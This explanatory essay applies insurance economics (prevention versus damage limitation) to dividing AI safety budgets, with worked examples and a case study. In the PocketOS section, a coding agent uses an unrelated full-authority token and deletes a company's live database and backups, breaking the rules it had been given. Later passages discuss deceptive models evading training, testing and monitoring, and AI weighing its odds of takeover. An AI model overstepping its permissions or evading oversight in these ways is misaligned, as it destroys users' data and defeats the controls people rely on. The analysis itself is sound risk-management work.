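# Dividing Effort Between Preventing AI Failures and Limiting Their Damage

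## Three ways to deal with a risk

Anyone who faces a possible loss can spend money in advance to make the loss less likely, to make it smaller if it happens, or to have somebody else bear it. A homeowner who worries about fire can replace old wiring, install sprinklers, or buy fire insurance. A company that worries about its AI systems can train them to behave, keep backups of whatever they might destroy, or buy liability insurance. Money is limited in both cases, so a dollar spent on one of the three can't be spent on the other two.

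Economists have had a theory of this choice since Ehrlich and Becker put all three options into one model in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972). Before 1960, economists had written very little about insurance markets or how people behave in them, according to Dionne and Harrington's *Insurance Economics* (1992). In the best-known study of the demand for insurance, Jan Mossin (1968) treated the amount at risk as fixed and analyzed how much cover to buy. Ehrlich and Becker let the buyer change the risk as well. Loubergé, in *Risk and Insurance Economics 25 Years After* (1998), counts their article among five that founded the economics of insurance and suggests it may be the first theoretical paper on risk management.

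They asked how much a person should spend on each of the three when all are available at a price (as restated in Gill and Ilahi's 2000 paper for the World Bank, *Economic Insecurity, Individual Behavior and Social Policy*). They also asked whether buying more of one makes the others less worth having, and found that the answer for insurance differed between the other two.

Ehrlich and Becker coined the terms "self-protection" for spending that lowers the probability of a loss and "self-insurance" for spending that lowers its size. Plainer words are "prevention" and "damage limitation". Specialists use "prevention" more broadly, and *Prevention and Precaution* (Courbage, Peter and colleagues, 2025) applies it to both activities. For anyone who has to split a budget between the two, the "prevention" that only lowers the probability of a loss is the useful sense.

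### The two-state model

A simple version of the problem has one period and two outcomes. A household starts with wealth w. It suffers a loss L in the bad state, which has probability p, and loses nothing in the good state. Its expected loss is pL, the probability times the size of the loss. In an invented example, a household worth $250,000 with a 1 percent chance of a $200,000 fire has an expected loss of $2,000.

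Now let the household spend x on prevention and y on damage limitation. The probability becomes p(x), which falls as x rises, and the loss becomes L(y), which falls as y rises. Its final wealth is then:

- in the good state, w − x − y
- in the bad state, w − x − y − L(y)

The household pays both sums whichever state occurs, because it has to spend the money before it knows which one will. Gill and Ilahi give the example of a farmer who builds a grain store in case the crops fail and pays for it in good years too.

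Suppose new wiring cuts the chance of fire from 1 percent to 0.6 percent, which lowers the expected loss from $2,000 to $1,200. If the household instead keeps the old wiring and installs a sprinkler that limits the damage to $80,000, a fire is as likely as before, but the expected loss falls to $800. Whether either purchase makes sense depends on its price. NIST, the US standards institute, made this calculation for real sprinklers in houses that already had smoke alarms. It weighted the benefits by the odds of a fire, subtracted the cost of installation, and found a net gain over 30 years of between $704 and $4,801 in 2005 dollars for a colonial-style house, and somewhat more for a townhouse or a ranch-style house. The range is wide because the gain depends on the assumptions used.

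Fire insurance shifts the loss to an insurer and leaves p and L unchanged. Under this kind of contract, called market insurance, the household pays a premium P in both states and receives a payout C in the bad one. Its wealth is w − x − y − P if nothing happens and w − x − y − P − L(y) + C if the house burns. If C equals L(y), the household is equally rich either way, and the insurer bears the expected loss of $2,000. A premium is "actuarially fair" if it equals the expected payout, P = pC. A fair policy lets the household move money from the good state to the bad one at a rate of p/(1 − p), giving up about one cent in the good state for every extra dollar in the bad.

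Gill and Ilahi point out that damage limitation, like insurance, moves money from the state without a fire to the state with one, which is why it is called "self-insurance". The last dollar the household spends on its sprinkler is lost if there is no fire, but saves many dollars' worth of property if there is one. Unlike an insurer, however, a household alone cannot pool its risk with thousands of others.

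The analogy has led some writers to stretch the term. Gill and Ilahi count precautionary savings as self-insurance. *Self-Protection and Self-Insurance for General Risk Models via a BSDE Approach* (Ceci and Cretarola, 2025) includes contingency reserves and even the choice of a higher deductible, the part of a claim that the policyholder bears. Savings help a family after a fire but don't reduce the damage to the house, so they aren't damage limitation in the strict sense, which has to reduce L.

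Before anyone can sort a measure into one category or the other, they also have to name the loss event, meaning the occurrence whose probability and size they are measuring. Ceci and Cretarola list smoke detectors under self-protection. That makes sense if the loss event is serious fire damage, which detectors make less likely. If the event is a fire, detectors belong with the sprinkler, because they don't stop fires from starting. The category of Gill and Ilahi's lightning rod likewise depends on whether the event is damage or a strike, since the rod lowers the probability of damage from a strike but not the number of strikes.

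Each extra unit of spending usually achieves less than the one before. The first repair to a dangerous circuit, for example, does more than the tenth. Peter (2024), in *The economics of self-protection*, notes that economists often model this by having p(x) fall steeply at first and then flatten out. The marginal return on either activity is the fall in expected loss from the next unit of spending. This is −p′(x)L(y) for prevention and −p(x)L′(y) for damage limitation, where the prime marks a rate of change.

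Peter's survey also covers the many ways economists have complicated this picture since 1972. In some versions, people spend the money in one period and face the danger in the next. Others include both a small possible loss and a large one. In those versions, Peter would not call an activity "self-protection" if it reduces the chance of the large loss but increases the chance of the small one by more. Real losses come in many more than two sizes. A loss distribution has a fat tail when extreme losses are common enough to dominate the average.

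### Why expected loss is not the whole story

If people cared only about expected loss, nobody would buy insurance at more than the fair price, and insurers have staff to pay. Economists explain the purchase with expected utility. They assume that a person attaches a value, u, to each level of wealth and ranks risky prospects by the average of those values, weighted by probability:

(1 − p) × u(wealth in the good state) + p × u(wealth in the bad state)

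A person is risk-averse if each further dollar adds less to u than the one before. Losing $200,000 out of $250,000 then lowers u more than 200,000 times as much as losing one dollar, so the person will pay more than the expected loss to avoid the gamble. How much more depends on the shape of u. With a logarithmic curve, a common textbook choice, the household above would pay up to almost $4,000 a year for full cover, about twice its expected loss. The insurer can accept less because it holds many such risks at once, and a single fire barely affects its finances. The teaching site EconPort treats insurers as risk-neutral, meaning that they consider only the expected payout. Any premium between the expected loss and the most the household would pay leaves both sides better off.

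Risk aversion also changes the sums for spending on the risk itself. For prevention, Ehrlich and Becker's rule in the absence of insurance is to keep spending up to the point where

−p′(x) × [u(good) − u(bad)] = (1 − p) × u′(good) + p × u′(bad)

In a passage quoted by the blog Healthcare Economist, they describe the left side as the marginal gain from reducing p and the right side as the marginal cost. The gain is the drop in probability that the last dollar achieves, multiplied by how much worse the bad state is than the good one. The cost is the satisfaction the same dollar would have bought, and it arises in both states because the dollar is gone in both. Loubergé concludes that because protection has a cost, eliminating a risk completely is generally not the best policy. This holds for a house fire, but it is less clear that it holds for every loss AI might cause.

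### From a deleted database to a permanent loss

A company that lets an AI coding agent change its customer database runs the risk that the agent will delete it. Training the model to ask before taking destructive steps lowers p. Backups don't change p, but they lower L, perhaps from the cost of rebuilding years of records to the cost of an afternoon spent restoring them. *Strategic Risk Reduction* (Chong, 2026) classifies measures against ordinary cyber risk in the same way, with access controls and phishing training as self-protection and backups and disaster recovery as self-insurance. A liability policy pays customers' claims but doesn't restore the records.

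If we again invent figures, and say there is a 2 percent chance of a $1 million loss, the expected loss is $20,000. Training that halves the chance reduces the expected loss to $10,000, while backups that limit the loss to $50,000 reduce it to $1,000. The backups reduce the expected loss far more and are probably cheaper too, but the example favors them because a database, unlike some things, can be copied.

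Agents that delete databases are one example of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers and users did not intend. The term applies regardless of how much harm results, and much misaligned behaviour does negligible harm. Loss of control is at the other extreme. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term for scenarios in which nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems, and people could get control back only at extreme cost or not at all.

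Definitions of loss of control have varied. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which draws on safety engineering, quotes an earlier edition of the same international report, which required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". It also quotes the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which describes the risk as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The European definition sets no condition about regaining control, so, read literally, it could include a model that ignores the off switch for an hour.

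The 2026 wording is the most helpful for dividing effort between prevention and damage limitation, because it separates two situations that call for different preparations. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole scheme on the difference between recovery that is "extremely costly" and recovery that is "impossible". If recovery is extremely costly, preparation can make it less so, and L(y) still has some slope. If recovery is impossible, any measure that limits the damage has to be in place beforehand and work during the failure. Recovery can be impossible even if humanity survives, since the paper allows for outcomes from dystopian futures to the complete marginalisation of humanity, all locked in indefinitely.

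*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) divides the range into Deviation, Bounded loss of control and Strict loss of control. Only Strict loss of control is both permanent and global. The deleted database would presumably count as a Deviation. The *Playbook* does not treat Deviations as loss of control, though it says some contained ones may be early warnings of the other two categories.

The range is so wide partly because the damage a bad tendency does depends on what the system is able to do. The same tendency to cut corners can waste a minute in a chatbot and wipe out a company's records in an agent with the right password. If a system could hide from the people looking for it, the damage might have no obvious upper limit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists capabilities that loss of control would require, including evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans, and adds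 that a system must also have the propensity to use them harmfully. On this account, misalignment makes loss of control more likely, but it may not be necessary. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI causes enough disruption.

Some things also cannot be replaced. Cook and Graham, two economists who took up Ehrlich and Becker's theory, observed that it deals with goods that a market can value and replace, and that no similar theory existed for irreplaceable ones. Human control over the future has no price the way a burnt house does, so the "wealth" in the two-state model becomes a loose figure of speech when the loss is extinction or permanent disempowerment. It still makes sense to lower the probability of such an event or to limit its severity, since some versions would be worse than others. Buying insurance against it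 makes much less sense, because there may be nobody left to collect.

Experts disagree about how likely these extreme cases are and how bad they would be. Before that disagreement is resolved, the people allocating money and talent have to decide whether to put the next unit of effort into lowering p or lowering L.

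## Which AI safety measures prevent and which limit damage

Suppose a company runs an AI agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps the agent's actions from affecting the company's other systems. If the loss event is "the model is misaligned", the sandbox limits damage, because the model is just as misaligned but can do less harm. If the loss event is "a misaligned model causes a disaster", the same sandbox is prevention, because it makes the disaster less likely.

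Whether a measure counts as prevention or damage limitation can also depend on whose loss is considered. The economist Kangoh Lee points out in *Wealth Effects on Self-Insurance and Self-Protection against Monetary and Nonmonetary Losses* (2005) that a fire extinguisher reduces the damage to the house that contains it and lowers the chance that the fire reaches other houses. It therefore limits damage for the owner and serves as prevention for the neighbours, who don't pay for it. Similarly, a developer's plan for containing its own runaway system serves as prevention for everyone outside the company.

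Calling a safety measure prevention or damage limitation doesn't change its value. If an agent has a 10 percent chance per year of starting to do something destructive, the problem then has a 20 percent chance of spreading, and the loss is $5 million if it spreads, the expected loss is $100,000 a year. Containment that halves the chance of spread cuts this to $50,000. If failure means the destructive start, containment limits damage, because the chance of failure stays at 10 percent while the average loss per failure falls from $1 million to $500,000. If failure means the $5 million loss, containment is prevention, because it cuts the annual chance of failure from 2 percent to 1 percent.

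The choice of event matters when using Ehrlich and Becker's results, because their basic model has a single size of loss in the bad state. In the example, the average loss is $1 million, but four starts out of five cost nothing and the fifth costs $5 million. A risk-averse company cares about that spread, which the average doesn't show. It is safer to choose an event after which the losses are all roughly the same size, which here means the disaster.

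For loss of control, the *Playbook* by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) offers several candidates for what counts as the failure. It sorts scenarios by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). It separates a Deviation from Bounded loss of control at the economic threshold US agencies use to identify national-level events. If an emergency plan keeps a bounded event from becoming permanent, it limits the damage from Bounded loss of control and also prevents Strict loss of control. Two officials who agree on what the plan does could therefore still assign it to different budgets.

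### From a first failure to a final loss

It is often easier to leave the labels aside and write out the steps between a failure and the harm:

expected loss = P(failure starts) × P(failure spreads, given that it started) × loss given spread

A failure "starts" here when a system in use takes a harmful action that nobody intended. The formula leaves out failures that start but don't spread. Including them adds P(failure starts) × P(no spread, given that it started) × the smaller loss, which could be most of the total expected loss for an agent that makes many minor mistakes.

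| Measure | What it mainly lowers | If the loss event is a failure starting | If the loss event is a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Chance of a start | Prevention | Prevention |
| Pre-deployment testing | Chance of a start | Prevention | Prevention |
| Limits on permissions | Chance of a start and of spread | Both | Prevention |
| Monitoring | Chance of spread | Damage limitation | Prevention |
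| Shutdown | Chance of spread | Damage limitation | Prevention |
| Backups | Loss given spread | Damage limitation | Damage limitation |
| Manual fallbacks | Loss given spread | Damage limitation | Damage limitation |
| Food and power reserves | Loss given spread | Damage limitation | Damage limitation |

Testing counts as prevention alongside training only when developers act on the results by retraining or withholding a model that fails. If the loss event were misalignment itself, testing would count as damage limitation, because it detects misaligned models without making misalignment less likely.

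Monitoring has a similar weakness, because an alarm is useful only if someone can act on it in time. The chance of stopping a failure is the chance that the monitor catches it multiplied by the chance that shutdown works once the alarm sounds. If a monitor catches 90 percent of failures and shutdown works in half of those cases, together they stop 45 percent of failures.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, draw part of this distinction. They use "forward alignment" for attempts to make a system safe through training and design, and "backward alignment" for monitoring, adversarial evaluation and governance controls, which reduce the harm from imperfectly aligned systems. Stix and colleagues divide measures into governance interventions, such as emergency plans and rules on acceptable deployments, and technical ones, such as testing and monitoring. That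 division is useful for deciding who does the work, but its governance category includes both deployment rules, which make a failure less likely to start, and emergency plans, which make it less likely to spread.

Forward alignment alone probably can't eliminate the chance that a failure starts. Stix and colleagues argue that even if researchers solved alignment, a malfunction could still cause a loss of control. They therefore recommend giving a system only the permissions its task requires, which security engineers call least privilege.

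The chain needs more steps for the most extreme losses. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) trace it from a hazard to real-world effects, large-scale propagation, failed intervention, civilization-scale catastrophe, failed recovery and permanent loss. They insist that each step needs its own evidence, since proving that AI can cause serious harm does not prove that the harm would spread or last. They also describe how people could become permanently disempowered without an acute disaster, by gradually handing over decisions until they have no realistic way to take them back. A chain that begins with a sudden failure fits this case badly because the process may have no clear starting point.

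### Prevention, response and resilience

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) gives the best-known version of the chain for extreme risks, with three layers of defence. It predates most of the work on AI loss of control. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to occur. Response, which includes mitigation work done in advance, makes a catastrophe less likely to grow into a severe global one. Resilience makes a global catastrophe less likely to end in extinction.

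For a given risk, the probability of extinction over some period is

p = c × g × e

where c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that the catastrophe becomes global, given that it has happened, and e is the probability that everyone dies out, given a global catastrophe.

This formula has no L because it treats the loss as fixed at human extinction and includes only its probability. All three layers, including stockpiled food, are therefore self-protection in the economists' sense. If the loss event is instead the initial catastrophe, response and resilience are damage limitation.

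Because p is the product of the three numbers, halving any of them halves p. With made-up values of 10 percent for c, 20 percent for g and 5 percent for e, the probability of extinction is 0.1 percent, and halving any one value brings it to 0.05 percent. But cutting one percentage point from e lowers p by 0.02 percentage points, four times as much as cutting one from g, because a point is a fifth of e and only a twentieth of g. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore compare relative changes and ask which probability people can halve the most times with the money available.

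A probability near 100 percent may be very hard to halve. For example, if a large asteroid strikes and causes a catastrophe, the catastrophe will almost certainly be global, so money does more good when spent on deflecting asteroids or securing food than on trying to keep the catastrophe local.

They also apply the scheme to an AI agent that rapidly improves and kills people to stop them from interfering with its objectives. This is an "agency risk", in which something deliberately tries to reach everybody and might anticipate the survivors' plans. Food reserves that would carry a population through a failed power grid could do much less against an adversary that knows where the food is. So the value of e for the same reserves depends on which kind of failure got past the other defences.

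### Measures that do both

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that the boundaries between their layers "aren't crisp" and that one activity may help at several stages. Economists call such activities "self-insurance-cum-protection", which Lee discusses in *Risk Aversion and Self-Insurance-cum-Protection* (1998). His later article gives the example of good brakes, which make a crash both less likely and less violent.

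If s is the amount spent on such a measure, the expected loss is p(s)L(s), and its marginal return is

−p′(s)L(s) − p(s)L′(s)

The expression adds the gain from a lower probability to the gain from a smaller loss. A measure that halves both p and L cuts the expected loss to a quarter. When separate teams handle prevention and recovery, an evaluator can easily undervalue such a measure by counting only one of its effects. Chong notes that models of this kind tie the two effects together, so the buyer has less freedom than with two separate measures. For example, a buyer cannot choose brakes that soften crashes more but prevent fewer of them.

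A more cautious person won't necessarily want to spend more on a mixed measure, which reduces both the number and the size of AI failures. Lee's 1998 analysis found that the effect of greater risk aversion depends partly on the shapes of p(s) and L(s). *Risk aversion, prudence and self-insurance-cum-protection* (2026) found that it also depends on whether the probability of loss is above or below a threshold. In that model, the best level of spending is lower for people with more prudence, which in economics means a tendency to save more when the future looks riskier.

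Restricted permissions are the clearest example in AI of a measure that both prevents failures and limits damage. An agent with no password to the customer database can't start a failure there, and less is within its reach if something else goes wrong. Food and power reserves appear in the table as pure damage limitation, but *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* gives two further reasons to build them. Officials who know that people can survive a shutdown of vital infrastructure are more likely to order one in time, which lowers the chance that a failure spreads. Reserves may also worsen a system's estimate of its odds of taking over, which could lower the chance that a failure starts. The argument about officials is stronger because it holds for accidents as well as for hostile systems. Deterrence requires a system that plans ahead and knows about the reserves, and the paper supports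 it with reasoning but no test.

A measure can also help with one part of the chain and hurt another. The same paper warns that shutting down networks or power to contain a system would itself do great harm. Such a shutdown would lower the chance of spread but increase the loss.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Within two days, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an angry account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, gave its side in Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts differ on some of the causes but include the same command.

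The agent was working in staging, a separate environment for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live data. It did this through Railway's API, the interface programs use to send the company instructions. The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for a person to notice and step in.

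PocketOS had some prevention in place. By Crane's account, Cursor's built-in instructions and the project's own rules both told the agent not to run destructive commands unless a user asked for them. The separation between staging and production was supposed to keep experiments from affecting customers. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its action, but Crane's main conclusion doesn't depend on it. He argues that written instructions to a model are advice, and that the systems that carry out its commands must enforce the rules.

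There was damage limitation as well. Railway kept backups of the volume, and it gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion.

One token got past nearly all of this. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains, but it had authority over the whole account. He says that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed but that Railway's setup process didn't make it obvious which to choose. Either way, the token let a mistake in staging reach production. The backups were on the same volume as the data, so the command that deleted the data also deleted the backups or, in Abdelwahab's version, made them look unavailable. The 48-hour window applied only to deletions made in Railway's dashboard, and deletions through the API took effect at once. Railway had documented this, and an employee quoted the documentation in a support thread called *Postgress volume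 lost*, about a volume deleted on 13 April.

Crane was left with a three-month-old copy. He restored it and spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while drivers arrived for bookings that the rental firms had no record of. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents, lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. The data was eventually recovered, as Tom's Hardware also reported. Railway keeps disaster copies off site in case of hardware failure or natural disaster, and the agent's command had not destroyed them.

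The only safeguard that worked was a copy that somebody had made for a different kind of emergency and stored elsewhere. But a backup, like prevention, works only against particular events. Another customer, who had accidentally dropped data inside a running database, asked for the same recovery in the thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. Someone replied that these were "two very different scenarios", because Railway's snapshot was meant for the loss of a whole volume.

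Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API and to the backups themselves. Neither change stops an agent from sending a destructive command, so both limit damage if the failure is defined as the command. If the failure is defined as permanent deletion, both changes prevent it.

### When safeguards fail together

PocketOS's arrangement could have looked very safe on paper. Suppose the live data and the backups each have a 1 percent chance of being lost in a given year. The chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000 if the losses are independent, but 1 in 100 if both are on one volume and the danger is that someone deletes it.

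For any two failures A and B, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A). The shortcut P(A) × P(B) works only if A doesn't change the probability of B, which is why the factors in the chain, and in Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' formula, are conditional. At PocketOS, the relevant probability was the chance of losing the backups given that an agent with full authority had deleted the volume, and it was close to 100 percent.

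Dung and Mai apply the same arithmetic to alignment research. If ten safeguards each fail 10 percent of the time, independently, and any one of them is enough to prevent a disaster, all ten will fail at once one time in ten billion. If they all fail under the same conditions, the chance that all ten fail is still 10 percent, so having ten gives no more protection than having one.

Even a partly shared weakness can greatly reduce the benefit of combining safeguards. Suppose each safeguard fails 10 percent of the time, and half of those failures come from one cause that disables them all. Two safeguards then fail together about 5.3 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent if they were independent. Adding eight more lowers this only to about 5 percent, the probability of the common cause. At that point, a weaker layer that fails for different reasons can add much more protection than another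 layer of the same kind.

Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques to see how many of seven possible failure conditions they share. Three of the techniques fit easily into current training: learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and using weaker models or people to supervise stronger ones. All three were vulnerable to the same five conditions, including a model pretending to be aligned during training. Other combinations shared fewer vulnerabilities. For example, debate between two AI systems could withstand most of the conditions that might defeat direct intervention on a model's internal representations, and vice versa. Dung and Mai relied on their own judgment and call the results exploratory, and no experiment has measured how strongly the techniques' failures are correlated. The pattern is still plausible because the three techniques that overlap most work by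 similar means.

All seven techniques act on the chance that a failure starts. A common cause can also affect more than one stage of a failure, and better prevention can then make containment look worse. If half of 100 potential failures are crude and half are subtle, a monitor that catches 90 percent of the crude ones and 20 percent of the subtle ones misses 45. If pre-deployment testing then removes 90 percent of the crude failures and none of the subtle ones, only 55 failures start, but the monitor still misses about 40 of them. The chance that a failure spreads once it has started rises from 45 percent to 74 percent, and the number that get through falls by only a tenth. A planner who multiplied the new chance of a start by the old chance of spread would expect about 25 to get through. Deceptive models would be a severe version of this problem, because the same ability could get them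 past training, testing and monitoring.

People and infrastructure can also be common causes. Sienicki and Sienicki model preventive control separately from recovery, but caution that this "does not imply independent causes", because the same institutions may support both. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), the RAND researcher Brian Jackson draws on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow held that in complex systems with little slack, failures interact in ways that nobody can foresee, so some accidents will happen however good the safety devices are. Jackson expects AI agents to make this worse, because they act fast and companies are adding them to systems that are already complex. The theory is a reason to prepare for such accidents, but it does not show how much to spend because it gives no rate for them.

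Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that their formula leaves out interactions between layers. They do discuss "risk factors", which weaken several defences but don't themselves threaten extinction. Their example is the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack on another airport had diverted traffic to the one where they collided, and the congestion stopped planes from using the separate taxiing routes that normally kept them apart. The paper also passes on the advice not to store the plan for a power cut on a computer, advice that would have been useful at PocketOS.

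## How to divide a fixed budget

Suppose a planner has chosen a loss event and has a fixed budget B to spend on it, with x going to prevention and y to damage limitation, so that x + y = B. The planner is risk-neutral and wants only to minimize the expected loss, p(x)L(y).

If one activity has a higher marginal return than the other, the planner gains by moving a dollar to it. At the best split the two returns, −p′(x)L(y) and −p(x)L′(y), are therefore equal. Dividing both by p(x)L(y) gives

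−p′(x)/p(x) = −L′(y)/L(y)

The left side is the share of the remaining probability that the next dollar removes, and the right side is the share of the remaining loss that it removes. A dollar that cuts the probability by 2 percent is worth as much as one that cuts the loss by 2 percent, because either cuts their product by 2 percent. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues compare halvings for the same reason.

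The rule does not depend on p₀ and L₀, the probability and the loss before any spending. If p(x) is p₀ times the fraction that remains after x dollars of prevention, then p₀ multiplies both p′ and p, and it cancels. L₀ cancels in the same way. Two officials who put the chance of an AI disaster at 1 percent and 20 percent can still agree on how to split the money if they agree on what share of the risk each dollar removes. They may disagree about that share. A disaster that causes ten times the loss may also be harder to contain, and then L(y) differs in shape as well as height.

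The starting levels do affect how large the budget should be. Cutting the expected loss by 1 percent saves $1 million if that loss starts at $100 million, but only $10,000 if it starts at $1 million. A planner who could choose the budget B would keep adding to it until the last dollar reduced the expected loss by one dollar.

### A worked example

Take some invented figures, in millions of dollars. The budget is 10, and

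p = 0.10/(1 + x), L = 1000/√(1 + y)

With no spending, there is a 10 percent chance of losing $1 billion, so the expected loss is $100 million. A $10 million budget is split into x million for prevention and y million for limiting damage. At the margin, another million removes a share 1/(1 + x) of the probability if spent on prevention, or 1/(2(1 + y)) of the loss if spent on limiting damage. The expected loss is lowest when these shares are equal, which means 1 + x = 2(1 + y). Since x + y = 10, the best split is $7 million for prevention and $3 million for limiting damage.

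| Prevention | Damage limitation | Probability | Loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 1000 | 100 |
| 7 | 3 | 1.25% | 500 | 6.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.67% | 408 | 6.80 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.91% | 1000 | 9.09 |
| 0 | 10 | 10% | 302 | 30.2 |

The best split puts $7 million into prevention, which halves the probability of failure three times, and $3 million into damage limitation, which halves the loss once. An even split is only 9 percent worse, while spending everything on damage limitation is almost five times as bad. In this example, a planner who is unsure of the curves therefore risks much less with a rough mix than by spending everything on one side, which could be the wrong one.

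The proportions also depend on the size of the budget. The first $1 million should all go to prevention, because up to that point prevention removes the larger share. After that, prevention should get two of every three dollars.

With a $10 million budget, the last dollar removes only about 78 cents of expected loss, so a planner free to choose the budget would spend only about $8.9 million. If the possible loss were $10 billion, the best budget would be about $25 million, but a planner who still had only $10 million would split it 7 to 3 as before.

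Some models of real spending show curves that flatten in this way. In *Multi-Objective Planning for Healthcare Facility Resilience* (2026), the first $100 million spent on hardening health-care facilities cuts both economic loss and disruption to services by more than half, and each later increment achieves less. The number of comparable disasters needed to recover the cost rises from about 0.11 for the smallest budget to 0.60 for the largest. A planner who expected 0.3 such disasters over the life of the upgrades would therefore profit from the smallest program but lose money on the largest.

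### When a mix is wrong

Spending the whole budget on one side can be best even when each additional dollar saves less than the last. Suppose each million spent on prevention removes 20 percent of the remaining probability of a failure, and each million spent on damage limitation removes 10 percent of the remaining loss if one occurs. If the expected loss starts at $100 million, the first million of prevention saves $20 million and the second saves $16 million. But another million of prevention always cuts the remaining expected loss by 20 percent, compared with 10 percent for damage limitation, however much the planner has already spent on each. With a $10 million budget, spending everything on prevention leaves an expected loss of $10.7 million, an even split leaves $19.3 million, and spending everything on damage limitation leaves $34.9 million.

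Splitting the budget is best only if the *proportional* return falls as spending rises and the budget is large enough that the better activity loses its advantage. Similarly, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend funding all three of their layers of defence when the budget is large, but note that a small budget may run out while one layer still offers the largest gain per unit spent.

Some economic models rule out by assumption a corner solution, in which one activity gets nothing. Li, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Self-protection and insurance demand with convex premium principles*, assume that effort lowers the probability of a loss at a diminishing rate, and that its cost starts near zero and rises ever faster. The first dollar of prevention then achieves so much that every sensible plan includes some. These assumptions simplify the mathematics, but a model built on them can't show whether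 prevention deserves any money.

Increasing returns also produce all-or-nothing answers. For example, an alignment method might cost $8 million to develop, do nothing until it is finished, and then cut the probability of disaster from 10 percent to 1 percent. Damage limitation works as in the table. With $10 million, a planner who finishes the method and spends the remaining $2 million on damage limitation reduces the expected loss to $5.8 million. Spending the full $10 million on damage limitation leaves an expected loss of $30.2 million. An even split is the worst of the three, at $40.8 million, because $5 million goes to a method that is never finished. With only $7 million, the planner can't finish the method and should spend nothing on it.

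A planner who has almost finished hardening a system may also do better to finish than to spread the money, even if returns have been diminishing. In the health-care model, the last steps of hardening save less money than the first, but each removes a larger share of the remaining losses, and the final step removes all of them. Few defences against AI failures are likely to reduce losses to exactly zero, so this exception probably matters more for hospitals than for AI.

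A planner also has to check that a split with equal marginal returns is the best one. Chong constructs an example with a 30 percent chance of a loss of 1, in which three combinations balance marginal gains and costs. Two are equally good. One cuts the probability to 18 percent and the loss to 0.98, and the other cuts the probability to 28 percent and the loss to 0.83. The third lies between them and is slightly worse, but a planner who looked only at marginal returns would have no reason to change it. The difference is only about 0.03 percent, and Chong's planner considers the worst half of outcomes instead of all of them, but the difference could be larger with other gain or cost curves.

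A harmful side effect can also make it best to spend nothing on an activity. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models a defender who divides a fixed budget between detecting attacks and preventing them. A mix is best against weaker attackers, but above a certain level of attacker capability, all the money should go to prevention because detection in this model can add to the most extreme losses. The stronger that effect, the lower the level of attacker capability at which detection should get nothing. The theorem assumes the attacker's capability is fixed, though real attackers and defenders both improve. The result is also not a reason to cut monitoring that lacks this side effect.

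### Substitutes in value, sometimes complements in cost

Two activities are substitutes if doing more of one lowers the value of the other, and complements if doing more of one raises the other's value. Measured in dollars saved, prevention and damage limitation are substitutes. Prevention saves less when a failure would do less damage, and damage limitation saves less when a failure is less likely. The cross-derivative of the expected loss, p′(x)L′(y), is positive because both factors are negative.

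The effect can be large. In the earlier database example, training saves $10,000 in expected loss if the company has no backups, but only $500 if it has them. Backups save $19,000 without the training and $9,500 with it. If two teams each calculated their savings while ignoring the other, they would report a total of $29,000, even though the expected loss was only $20,000 to begin with. But the training halves the expected loss whether or not there are backups, which is why the rule for dividing the budget compares the share of the loss each measure removes.

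Costs can work in the opposite direction. Chong lets the buyer choose directly how much to take off the probability, here called q, and how much to take off the loss, m. The bill is a joint cost, c(q, m). A buyer who cares about expected loss then minimises

c(q, m) + (p₀ − q)(L₀ − m)

Lowering the probability of failure by one percentage point reduces the value of removing a dollar of loss by one cent. If it also reduces the cost of removing that dollar by more than one cent, damage limitation becomes a better buy, and the two activities are complements overall. This requires the cross-derivative of c to be below −1. With a smaller saving, the two activities are still substitutes, but weaker ones.

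Chong uses examples from ordinary cyber risk to show three ways the costs of prevention and recovery can be related. Each raises the other's cost when they compete for the same IT staff and capacity. They cost less together when an upgrade gives both teams shared information and saves them from paying the same setup costs twice. Neither affects the other's price when a company buys them from separate vendors. Ceci and Cretarola's model covers only this last case, because it adds the two costs together.

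For a company that uses AI agents, the shared cost might be an inventory of every agent, what each can change, and where the backups are. Staff need it both to restrict permissions and to restore what an agent has destroyed. Suppose the inventory costs $2.5 million, each of the two jobs costs another $500,000, and the company faces an expected loss of $5 million. Restricting permissions halves the probability of a failure, and better recovery halves the damage if one occurs. Either job alone would cost $3 million and save $2.5 million, so a company that assessed them separately would reject both. Together they would cost $3.5 million and save $3.75 million.

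### If nobody knows whether prevention can work

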